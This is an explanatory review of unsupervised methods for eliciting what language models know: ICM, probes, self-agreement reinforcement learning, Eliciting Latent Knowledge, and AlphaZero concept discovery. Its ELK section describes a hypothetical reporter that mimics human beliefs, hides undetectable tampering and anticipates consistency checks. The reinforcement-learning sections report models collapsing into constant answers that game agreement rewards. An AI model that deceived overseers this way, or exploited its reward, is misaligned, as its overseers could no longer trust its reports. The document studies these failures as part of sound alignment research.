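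ICM might therefore avoid a prominent competing concept by chance, or settle on an easy one that bootstrapping would avoid. Bootstrapping followed the prompt on Civil Comments but not on LIAR. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues mention in a blog post about the work that bootstrapping labelled all the liberal answers correct on the political value claims from the confidence test.

### Combining predictors and adding easy examples

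Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, both using probes. The first was ensembling, which combines many predictors. Even if the most prominent concept is the wrong one, a less prominent concept may be the intended one, and an ensemble gives it a chance to influence the result.

Each ensemble contained 128 or 256 probes. Some ensembles used probes that pointed in random directions. Others used PCA, where the first probe follows the direction in which the hidden states vary most and each later probe follows the direction with the most remaining variation. The algorithm adds the probes one at a time. It first reverses any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on at least half of the training examples, so that the probes don't cancel out. The final score for each example is the sum of the scores from all the probes.

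This procedure can dilute the influence of a rival concept, but it cannot identify which probe tracks the truth. If many probes partly track the rival, their sum will too.

The second remedy uses labelled examples from an easier task to exclude rivals. Here the easy task was to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger. Canavan and colleagues used these examples in two ways:

- They trained a single probe to satisfy the CCS penalties on the unlabelled hard examples and to match the correct labels on the easy ones.
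- They weighted the probes in an ensemble by how well each one did on the easy examples.

The second approach measures each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Chance level is 0.5. Each probe's weight is proportional to exp[(AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1], so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. This weighting can still be too weak in an ensemble of 256 probes. If one probe had an AUROC of 0.9 and the other 255 were at chance, the good probe would get only about 18% of the total weight.

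Neither ensembles of PCA probes nor Cluster-Norm reliably kept a rival concept from replacing the intended one. Ensembles avoided the political rival on LIAR, where every other method failed, but did not avoid toxicity on Civil Comments. Canavan and colleagues conclude that ensembles make the methods more robust to some rivals but do not solve the problem. They also tried making every probe's scores equally spread out, so that a few probes would not dominate the ensemble, but this lowered accuracy on the maths problems with the professor. Cluster-Norm, an earlier method that groups similar examples and subtracts each group's average hidden state, did not appreciably improve results on the same problems.

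Another weakness of easy examples is that they can exclude a rival only if it gives wrong answers on them. No professor appears in the statements about numbers, so a probe that responds both to truth and to a professor's agreement could label all of them correctly and still fail on the maths problems. Adding easy examples in which a professor is wrong would help, but people would first have to suspect that professors were influencing the labels. Training only on easy examples also works less well when the easy task differs too much from the hard one, according to a commenter on Shrivastava and colleagues' post who was apparently involved in the research.

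### Why the failure goes unnoticed

People use unsupervised labelling because they don't have correct labels, which would show when a method has found the wrong concept. The other signs of success look the same for a rival concept as for the intended one. The table shows the results to expect in three clear-cut cases.

| Sign | Labels are random | Labels follow a rival | Labels follow the intended concept |
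|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual predictability | low | high | high |
| Contradictions after repair | few or none | few or none | few or none |
| A model trained on the labels can predict new ones | no | yes | yes |
| Accuracy, if someone could measure it | about 50% | depends on how often the concepts agree | high |

Random labels can be detected without an outside check, because neither the model nor anything trained on its labels can predict them. Labels that follow a rival concept are predictable, so they fail only the outside check. On the maths problems, a method that always followed the professor would have the same 50% accuracy as a coin flip, but its labels would be perfectly systematic. The sun-poem result was also no better than chance, so it could reflect either random labels or a rival concept.

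Coherent examples had an advantage in the persona experiments in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026). A coherent rival concept would have the same advantage, so a model would probably learn it thoroughly. The paper also found that models prompted with ICM's labels gave logically consistent answers more often than models prompted with golden labels, so consistency is a poor test of correctness. Its warning sign for doubtful labels, low mutual predictability, works when the model's picture of a group has gaps or conflicts, but would not appear if the model confidently applied the wrong concept.

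Repeating the search from different random starts gives some protection. In the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, CCS probes from different starts gave different labels, which would have alerted a careful user that the data supported more than one labelling. When the prompt stated Alice's opinion, however, the different starts mostly led to the same wrong answer. Comparing two methods has the same weakness, since CCS and PCA tend to find the same prominent feature.

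Even people checking the labels can miss the problem if the rival concept usually gives the same label as the intended one. If the two match on 95% of examples, someone who checks 20 random labels and always knows the right answer will still find no mistakes about 36% of the time. The mistakes occur where the two concepts give different labels, and those may be the cases that matter most. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could measure a method's accuracy on those cases, so the method might appear to work until it failed catastrophically. Good results on standard benchmarks would not rule this out, because those benchmarks lack such rivals.

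People can test whether another concept is influencing the labels without knowing the correct ones. If they suspect that a professor's opinion is the influence, they can have the professor endorse the other solution and run the method again. If the labels change with the opinion, they depend on it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, but the checks only work for competing concepts that someone has thought of. Collin Burns had suggested that a model would contain few features resembling truth, so people could list them all and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because tracking the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as various superstitions, would help a model predict internet text.

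## Concepts the model represents weakly or not at all

A search for consistent labels can fail even without a rival concept, because the model may represent the intended concept only weakly or not at all. Low accuracy does not show which problem has occurred, which matters because a better prompt is enough in some cases while others require outside information.

### Three conditions and their tests

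A concept can fail to shape a model's labels for three reasons:

- The concept is absent. Nothing in the model's internal states tracks the distinction. For example, a model whose training text ended a year ago has no information about which of two towns had more rain last week.
- The concept is faint. Internal states track it, but so weakly that labels based on it are hardly more predictable than guesses.
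- The prompt does not reach the concept. The model can apply it well, but the task description and examples do not lead it to do so. The sun in the poem test is probably a concept of this kind.

The table shows what an experimenter should expect from three tests in clear-cut cases.

| Test | Absent | Faint | Not reached by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on correct labels | chance on new examples | somewhat above chance | high accuracy |
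| Prompt with a few correctly labelled examples | chance | small gain | large gain |
| Fine-tuning on golden labels | slow gains, if any, that continue as labels are added | moderate gains that take many labels | large gain from few labels, then little more |

A probe shows what information the model's internal states contain, but not whether the model uses it. With enough labels, a probe can learn a distinction the model does not represent. For example, a model without a concept of sarcasm might still track praise and exclamation marks, and a probe could combine the two. Training a similar classifier on simple word counts is one way to check for this. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's success is little evidence about what the model represents.

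Labelled examples in a prompt leave the model's weights unchanged, so a large gain from a few examples suggests that the model already had the ability. The experimenter should also try random labels, to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the examples' format. On Alpaca, random labels worked almost as well as correct ones, so by this test the original prompt had been the problem. On GSM8K, Shrivastava and colleagues found that random labels stopped helping after four examples, while correct labels kept raising accuracy up to sixteen. Two rounds of bootstrapping recovered much of this extra gain without any correct labels, so the model could already tell good solutions from bad ones. But a prompt can also teach a simple new rule, so this test is not conclusive either.

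Fine-tuning changes the weights, so high final accuracy could come from a concept the model already had or one it learned during fine-tuning. The number of labels needed is more informative. A hundred yes-or-no labels carry at most 100 bits, which is enough to pick out an existing concept but rarely enough to build a complicated one. If accuracy is still rising after thousands of labels, the model may be learning a new concept or strengthening a weakly represented one. Only a comparison with the probe can help separate these cases. ICM's weak results on the utilitarian part of ETHICS remain ambiguous because they could reflect a weakly represented concept or an unclear prompt.

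### Consistency draws out abilities but does not teach new ones

If consistency only brings out what a model already represents, extra golden labels should eventually help more than extra unlabelled examples. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this on GSM8K and Alpaca by increasing the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples. Fine-tuning on golden labels gained about 10 percentage points. Their simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing, or collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Generating the labels once, instead of renewing them during training, prevented the collapse, but the larger set still didn't improve accuracy.

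Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the larger training runs probably teach the model something new. They did not run ICM at this size, so it might do better than the simpler methods. But it also gets its labels from the model's existing predictions.

Model size also matters. On TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues found that ICM did moderately worse than golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but about as well with the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model may represent truth about these questions too weakly for the search to use. This evidence comes from one benchmark and two model sizes, and the benchmark's consistency rule reveals information about the true labels.

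The same researchers also trained reward models from two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet. They tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model has to give the better of two responses the higher score. Chance is 0.5. With ICM's labels, average accuracy was:

| Unlabelled pairs used for training | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
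| 512 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

More unlabelled data did help here, although both amounts are far below 30,000. ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs also beat training on 512 human labels, by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet. Compared with training on 5,000 human labels, ICM was still slightly ahead for Haiku but behind for Sonnet.

Two difficult subsets, Chat-hard and Math-debiased, account for part of Sonnet's shortfall. Most of the reward models scored near chance on them, while Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66, so the labels evidently supplied something that consistency had not. But 5,000 human labels did not generally improve the weaker model in the same way, which suggests that Sonnet already represented the distinction weakly and the labels strengthened it. A probe could test this.

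An experiment in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* shows a similar ceiling. A chat model with 1 billion parameters searched for coherent answers to sets of 100 GSM8K questions. Its accuracy started at 25%, peaked at 46% in an average run and fell to 36% by the fortieth and last round. Meta, the model's developer, reports 44% with a different prompt, so the search seems to have recovered roughly what the model could already do.

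### When a task is unrelated to the training text

The same paper describes the extreme case, in which the questions have nothing in common with the examples the model learned from. The optimality gap, which measures how improbable the true labels are under the model, then goes to infinity.

If the model does not represent a concept at all, it gives each correct label on a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.5, however many other labels it sees. Each question then reduces coherence by one bit, so the gap grows without limit as the dataset grows. If each bit requires 400 human labels, guaranteeing 90% accuracy would take 400 for every question in the dataset, far more than labelling the questions directly.

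The guarantee is very cautious, so these numbers are not forecasts. Even if the model gave every correct label a probability of 0.95, the guarantee would require about 30 outside labels per question. But it explains why a longer search does not help when the model lacks the concept, because the true labels are then no more probable than any other labelling and the search does not favour them. The paper recommends keeping the number of unlabelled questions roughly in line with the number of relevant examples the model was trained on.

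### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Since 2025, researchers have also used agreement as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model's answers determine its rewards, and training on those rewards changes the answers it gives in the next round. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question, treated the most common one as correct and rewarded the model for giving it. They trained on the test questions, but without the correct answers.

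The table shows percentage accuracy before and after this training. AIME and MATH-500 consist of maths problems. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options, so guessing scores 25%.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
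| Llama 3.1 8B (chat) | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The method helped most in maths, where a model may find the right answer in some attempts and miss it in others. It helped much less on GPQA, where most of the models started only slightly above chance and their votes contained little knowledge to reinforce. Mistral-Nemo solved fewer than 1% of the AIME problems beforehand and none afterwards.

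He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the basic mechanism. Suppose the majority answer has probability p. In an idealised update, its new probability is

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / [p · e^(1/β) + (1 − p)]

where β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the current model. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. Take a question on which the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time. With β = 1, three updates raise the wrong answer to 93% and reduce the right one to 4%. He and colleagues prove that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1, provided that it remains the majority answer and that every update makes it more probable.

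They also trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 maths problems, this time rewarding confidence rather than agreement. The model's answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more certain of its original answer.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Training on many questions at once can correct some wrong answers, because training on each question changes the same weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, calculated that less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question comes from that question's own reward, and the rest comes from the other questions in the batch. If the wrong votes have nothing in common, their effects on the weights largely cancel out, while the effects of the correct votes add up.

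To test this, they changed some correct rewards to incorrect ones and measured how closely the direction of the update matched the one produced by correct rewards. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means an unrelated one. When they changed about 20% of the rewards at random, the value stayed at about 1. When they changed the same share according to the length of the response, it fell to 0.29, so the pattern of the errors mattered far more than their number.

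Wilson and colleagues then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on majority votes and tested it on problems outside the training set. Of 66 hard problems that the model's majority had got wrong, it now got 13 right, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. Comparing the gains on all 500 test problems with those from correct rewards is more revealing:

| Reward used in training | Gain in accuracy of a single answer | Accuracy of the majority of 64 answers |
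|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 74.7% → 77.2% |
| Correct answers | 26.2 points | 74.7% → 84.5% |

When trained on majority votes, the model mostly learned to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. Rewards for correct answers improved the accuracy of the vote much more. This is strong evidence that training on agreement mainly draws out existing ability, though it comes from short runs with one model. Wilson and colleagues also point out that Qwen models, including this one, can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

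### How training on agreement entrenches errors

Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widespread misconceptions, though they did not test this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that extra samples reduce random variation in the vote, but that a bias in the model's most common answer generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

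Long training can also create shared errors. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used majority-vote rewards on 17,398 maths problems. At first, test accuracy rose about as fast as with correct rewards. It peaked after 400–600 steps, at 75% of the final level reached with correct rewards, then collapsed. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by a standard answer that hardly depended on the question, which earned the maximum reward because identical answers always agree. The paper recommends using a small set of correct answers to detect the peak and stop training there.

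*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that was asked how much sucrose a solution needs. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Both answers received full reward. The model could still do the calculations, so it gave wrong answers because training had suppressed an ability, not because it lacked one.

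He et al. found the same rise and fall with five rewards based on agreement or confidence. Some of the confidence rewards failed by encouraging very short answers or repetitive text. Adjusting the settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 128 or fewer training problems and became unstable with 512 or more. With 32 problems, accuracy on other maths tests improved even when almost all the initial majority answers were wrong.

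Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. Each problem pushes the model towards its own majority answer, but also affects weights that influence all answers at once, such as a general preference for 0. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to settle. The shared preference receives a push from every problem, so it grows just as fast as before. In Ding's model, the number of problems needed for collapse is roughly

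N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · G_a)

where λ is the strength of the shared influence, δ is the size of the initial random bias, and G_a shrinks as the model's initial confidence rises. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. For two possible answers and three samples per problem, a small shared bias grows only while the probability of each answer is between about 21% and 79%. A model that starts out more confident than that resists the collapse, whatever the number of problems.

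Simulations supported these predictions. In a small neural network, removing the shared influence prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory predicted whether a particular network would collapse no more accurately than a rule that always predicted collapse.

He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse as a test of what a model already knows. They define collapse as the point where the accuracy of the rewards falls below 1%. Across seven models, collapse took between 14 and 195 steps, and models that lasted longer generally gained more from later training on correct answers. He and colleagues describe the test as label-free, but measuring the accuracy of the rewards requires correct answers. Without them, an experimenter would need another sign of collapse, such as identical answers to different questions.

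Other safeguards include intervening when correct answers begin to disappear from the votes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that they reduce the reinforcement of errors but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

### Whether larger models will close the gap

Wen and colleagues accept that a model's existing abilities limit what ICM can do, but expect label-free methods to beat human labels once models are better than people at a wide range of tasks. Larger models should represent more concepts, and more clearly. The TruthfulQA and RewardBench results support this. Zuo and colleagues likewise argue that larger models produce more accurate votes. In their results, however, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored almost the same as the 7-billion-parameter version on AIME, and only a few points higher on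 the other two tests.

Better representation may help golden labels as much as it helps ICM. On RewardBench, the more capable model did better with ICM's labels, but 5,000 human labels helped it even more. A larger model may also represent more rival concepts.

A proper test would use base models of several sizes from the same family, and tasks on which the smallest model fails. At each size, researchers would run a probe, prompts with correct and random labels, ICM, and fine-tuning on 2,000 and 30,000 golden labels. The tasks should include one about events after the models' training data ended. If a label-free method beat chance on that task at any size, information about the answers would probably be leaking into the test.

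If Wen and colleagues are right, ICM's accuracy should approach that of fine-tuning on 30,000 golden labels as the models grow. If both improve but the gap between them remains, larger models represent more but still benefit from human labels. If probes improve while ICM does not, the model represents the concept more clearly, but ICM's search still fails to find it.

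## Distinctions that humans do not draw

Wen and colleagues base their hopes for label-free methods on future models being better than people, which could mean two things. A model has superhuman accuracy if it applies a human concept more reliably than people do, for example by spotting forged signatures that fool experts. It has a superhuman concept if it draws a useful distinction for which people have no concept. People can ask a model to find forged signatures even if they cannot recognise them themselves, but they cannot ask for a distinction they have never thought of.

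### Superhuman accuracy: guessing an author's gender

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on the Blog Authorship Corpus, a collection of posts by bloggers who had reported their own gender. Each pair contained one post by a man and one by a woman, and the model had to decide which was more likely to be the man's. The researchers also hired five annotators, all native speakers with long experience of reading and writing, to judge 48 training pairs and 100 test pairs.

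| Source of the judgements | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Five human annotators | 60 |
| Llama with labels from GPT-4o | 77.0 |
| Llama with ICM's labels | 79.7 |
| Llama with golden labels | 80.5 |

With only 100 test pairs, the annotators' score could be off by up to about 10 points, which is too little to explain the gap. But the annotators were five freelancers, and a specialist in writing style might do better.

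ICM may also have improved accuracy less than these figures suggest. When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment, the base model scored about 75% without any examples, compared with about 65% in the original paper. They suspect that a different prompt format explains part of the discrepancy. Many golden labels raised the score by only about three points, to 78%. In their experiment, the model was therefore far more accurate than the annotators even without examples.

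The experiment is good evidence of superhuman accuracy, but the concept was an ordinary human one. Everyone understands what it means for a man to have written a post, the prompt asked for exactly that, and the correct answers came from the writers' own reports.

### When no human word fits

A task description works by naming a concept to make it more salient. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that many of a model's concepts have no human name, and that even those that seem familiar probably differ from ours. Suppose a model's notion of high-quality code sorts 10% of programs differently from programmers' notion. A prompt asking for high-quality code fits both notions, so the labels could follow either one, and nobody could tell which without examining the programs that the two notions sort differently.

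Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary words may be enough to describe any concept, but they consider long descriptions too clumsy to use, much as conversation would be clumsy without the word "house". A more basic obstacle for labelling is that somebody has to understand a distinction before they can describe it.

Another objection is that models will come to share our concepts as they grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may narrow while models approach human ability but should widen once they exceed it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. The early layers of the chess-playing model it studied encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the model's strong play. The deeper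 layers may still contain these concepts in a form that is harder to read, so the drop alone does not show that new concepts have replaced them.

Base models are also likely to favour human judgement because predicting text often means predicting what its writers believe. The prompts in ICM's experiments ended with the words "I think this Claim is", followed by "True" or "False", and in ordinary text that last word depends on the writer's opinion. A fact that no writer knows can help a model predict some text, such as the reported result of an experiment, but it would rarely help predict a stated opinion.

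Many people are wrong about the questions in TruthfulQA, but others have written corrections, so a model can find the right answers by following these better-informed writers. ICM's good results on the benchmark therefore don't show that it could find a distinction that nobody has drawn, since no such writers exist for it. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to extract superhuman knowledge from very powerful base models, because the methods may fail where prominent and consistent human beliefs are wrong.

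### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this difficulty into a research problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible plan and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people.

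Some of these plans might let a robber replace the diamond with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera. The predicted footage would look perfect. But to predict it correctly, the predictor must represent the trick somewhere in its internal states, and the problem is to get this information out.

An obvious approach is to attach a "reporter", a further part of the network that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answers, and hope that it will also answer correctly in harder ones. Training could produce either of two reporters:

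- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal states into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond among those points and checks whether it is inside the room.
- The human simulator uses only the footage and the plan. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In every training situation, what people believe is also true, so the two reporters give identical answers. Their answers differ only when something has happened that people cannot detect, and people have no labels for those cases.

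More labels of the same kind would not help. In the sun-poem example, each informative answer multiplied the odds between the two concepts by 19. Here no answer is informative, so the odds never change. Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. Suppose people get 10 labels out of 1,000 wrong, and each label has a 0.95 probability of matching a given reporter's answer. The ten mistakes would multiply the odds in favour of the simulator by 19¹⁰, or about six trillion. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, to show that the problem remains even then.

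"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers ways to obtain labels for harder cases. One person could secretly tamper with the vault and then label the result, so that the labels cover tricks that someone watching the footage would miss. A reporter that imitated an ordinary viewer would get those cases wrong. But a reporter that imitated a more thorough viewer, able to check for every trick people can understand, would match all the new labels and still miss a theft that relied on physics unknown to anyone.

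AI assistants could expand what people understand, but they would have to teach people everything relevant that the predictor had learned. Christiano and colleagues argue that this could take far more computation than training the predictor, since training finds whatever predicts well, whether or not anyone can explain it. People could instead adopt the predictor's model of the world, but in the worst case that model would contain nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber", and they would again need a translation. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, calls learning this mapping between the predictor's model and people's own the core difficulty.

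These arguments show how training could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure, and real predictors may be easier to translate than the ones they imagine. Unlike their set-up, ICM also doesn't train a model to match human labels. But the model it uses has learned from human writing, which may bias it towards human beliefs before labelling begins.

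### Whether consistency favours the direct translator

Rules like those in ICM cannot distinguish the two reporters within a single situation. After a theft that nobody can detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the picture is false, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is there and the picture is accurate. Neither pair of answers contains a contradiction, and in each pair, either answer makes the other easy to predict.

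Human beliefs may not contain enough contradictions for simple consistency rules to detect them. In the author-gender experiment, the annotators' labels never broke the rule that only one post in a pair could be the man's, yet they were right on only 53.8% of the training pairs.

Comparing similar situations is a stronger test. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and hides the theft behind a fake screen, and in one of two runs the screen later rips where the camera can see it. The robber acts the same way in both runs up to that point, so the diamond must be missing in both. The table gives the answers of three possible reporters about the diamond.

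| Reporter | Screen rips | Screen stays intact | Theft by a method nobody understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | gone | gone | gone |
| Simple human simulator | gone | safe | safe |
| Simulator that anticipates comparisons | gone | gone | safe |

Comparing the first two situations exposes the simple simulator. The more careful simulator passes because it answers "gone" whenever people could discover the theft by making a comparison. It is wrong in the last column, but people don't know how to write a rule that this error would break. The rule about the screen worked because people understood how fake screens behave, so the check depended on human knowledge as much as on consistency.

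Penalising computation during training might still favour honesty over such careful cheating. If people choose the comparisons at random, a dishonest reporter might have to prepare for an enormous number of them, while the direct translator only has to look up the truth. Christiano and colleagues object that the computation needed to cheat depends mainly on how people check the answers, whereas the computation needed to translate may grow with the size of the predictor. For a large enough predictor, cheating could therefore take less computation. They consider this argument far from conclusive, and think a consistency check that strongly favours the translator may well exist.

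A later proposal would reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal states, on the grounds that a human simulator ignores most of what those states contain. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that could use the internal states as random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage, then describe that world. Its answers would vary as required and agree with the footage, but they would not tell people what had happened.

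As it stands, consistency favours the direct translator only where people can connect a hidden case to one they can check, or where telling the truth takes less computation. ICM has no term for how much computation a label takes, and in a model of human text, mutual predictability may well favour human judgements.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

The best evidence that superhuman concepts exist, and that people can learn them, comes from AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself by playing. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its internal states for concepts without naming any in advance. They defined a concept as a direction in those states, and worked as follows:

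1. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse sequences it had considered. They then looked for a simple direction along which the preferred sequence scored higher at every step.
2. They tested whether the concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Requiring a student that did not already know the concept eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
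3. They tested whether the concept was new, by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

The student improved much more from training on positions that illustrated one concept than from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the concepts contained something useful beyond general exposure to strong play. The test of whether the concepts are new to humans is weaker, because some players may know a pattern that is missing from a sample of grandmasters' games.

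Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
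|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the enemy king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles, but solved two of four new ones after studying this concept. Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only roughly, and they suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word.

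In this small experiment, the grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error is 0.12, but it would be at least 0.3 if each concept counted as one observation, so the gain is less certain than it appears. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A control group studying random AlphaZero positions would have tested this, as the equivalent comparison did for the student program.

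Even if the grandmasters learned exactly the intended concepts, chess is an easier case than labelling by a language model. AlphaZero was trained to win rather than to imitate people, so its training did not favour human judgement. Games also provide an outside check, because a player whose concept leads to worse moves will lose. People could also check AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026, by proof, so those discoveries do not show that anyone can elicit a distinction that people cannot check.

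### New words for a model's concepts

If existing words do not fit a concept, people could teach the model a new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues did this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) with Gemma 3, a chat model from Google with 4 billion parameters. They added a word to the model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Each training example contained a question, a request for an answer of the kind named by the new word, and a response that showed the concept.

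The experiment covered seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers, with 2,100 training examples for each. On 100 new questions, the words for these concepts closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training responses. Six of the words worked well, but the word for long answers closed only 36% of the gap.

The model could also describe what the new words meant, although it had never seen their definitions. To test a description, Hewitt and colleagues put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. Summaries of the model's answers to a set of questions about each word closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

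Some synonyms worked for models but would mean little to people, and could mislead them. For example, Gemma offered "lack" as a word for single-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

A description can also pass this test without matching the original concept. The description for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the trained word did. The instruction was to reply with random words or strings of characters, or to refuse to engage with the question. Such replies score as wrong, but giving them is different from answering incorrectly.

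All seven concepts have ordinary English names, so these results show only that the method works for concepts people already have. In a further experiment, Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a distinction specific to machines by training a word for responses to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference response. People have no everyday word for this property and could not easily judge it by reading. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's responses had the property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

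Part of this success may come from short answers. When the researchers used a word trained for short answers, 72% of the responses had the property, slightly more than with the word trained for that property. They argue that Gemma was not just writing short answers, because only 4% of its responses were short when the prompt asked for both high probability and more numbers. But only 24% of those responses had the higher probability, so it is unclear how much of the concept the word captured apart from brevity.

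The researchers also used Gemini's probabilities to identify which training responses had the property. In the earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues likewise used preference data to train a word for a model's own notion of a good response. So a new word can name a distinction that people do not draw, if something else can pick out examples of it. Nothing does this for the missing diamond, because if people trained a word for "what really happened" on situations they could check, every example would fit "what people believe happened" equally well.

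## Rewards built from a model's own concepts

Labels have their largest effect when developers turn them into rewards, because reinforcement learning pushes another model towards outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Several researchers still want to base rewards on concepts that models already have, because they trust human raters even less.

### The proposal

These researchers argue that a base model may already have a better understanding of honesty or helpfulness than a rater can apply in a few minutes. If so, developers can name a value, have the model label examples of it, and train on those labels instead of relying on thousands of fallible judgements from raters.

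Wen and colleagues would keep people involved at both ends of the process. Their plan builds on constitutional AI, an existing method in which a model judges responses against written principles, together called a constitution. It works as follows:

1. People write a principle for the assistant to follow.
2. ICM labels pairs of responses according to which one follows the principle more accurately.
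3. Developers train a reward model on these labels.
4. They use its scores to train an assistant by reinforcement learning.
5. People check that the model has interpreted the principle as they intended. Other AI systems can help, for example by pointing out flaws in responses.

People would therefore write principles and check interpretations instead of judging thousands of responses.

An older proposal uses no rewards. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth assumes that an AI system's concepts largely match human ones, and that the system contains a general search process that can work towards any goal. Researchers would find both the concept they want and the search process inside the system, then set that concept as the search process's goal. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in a system's internal terms than "human values".

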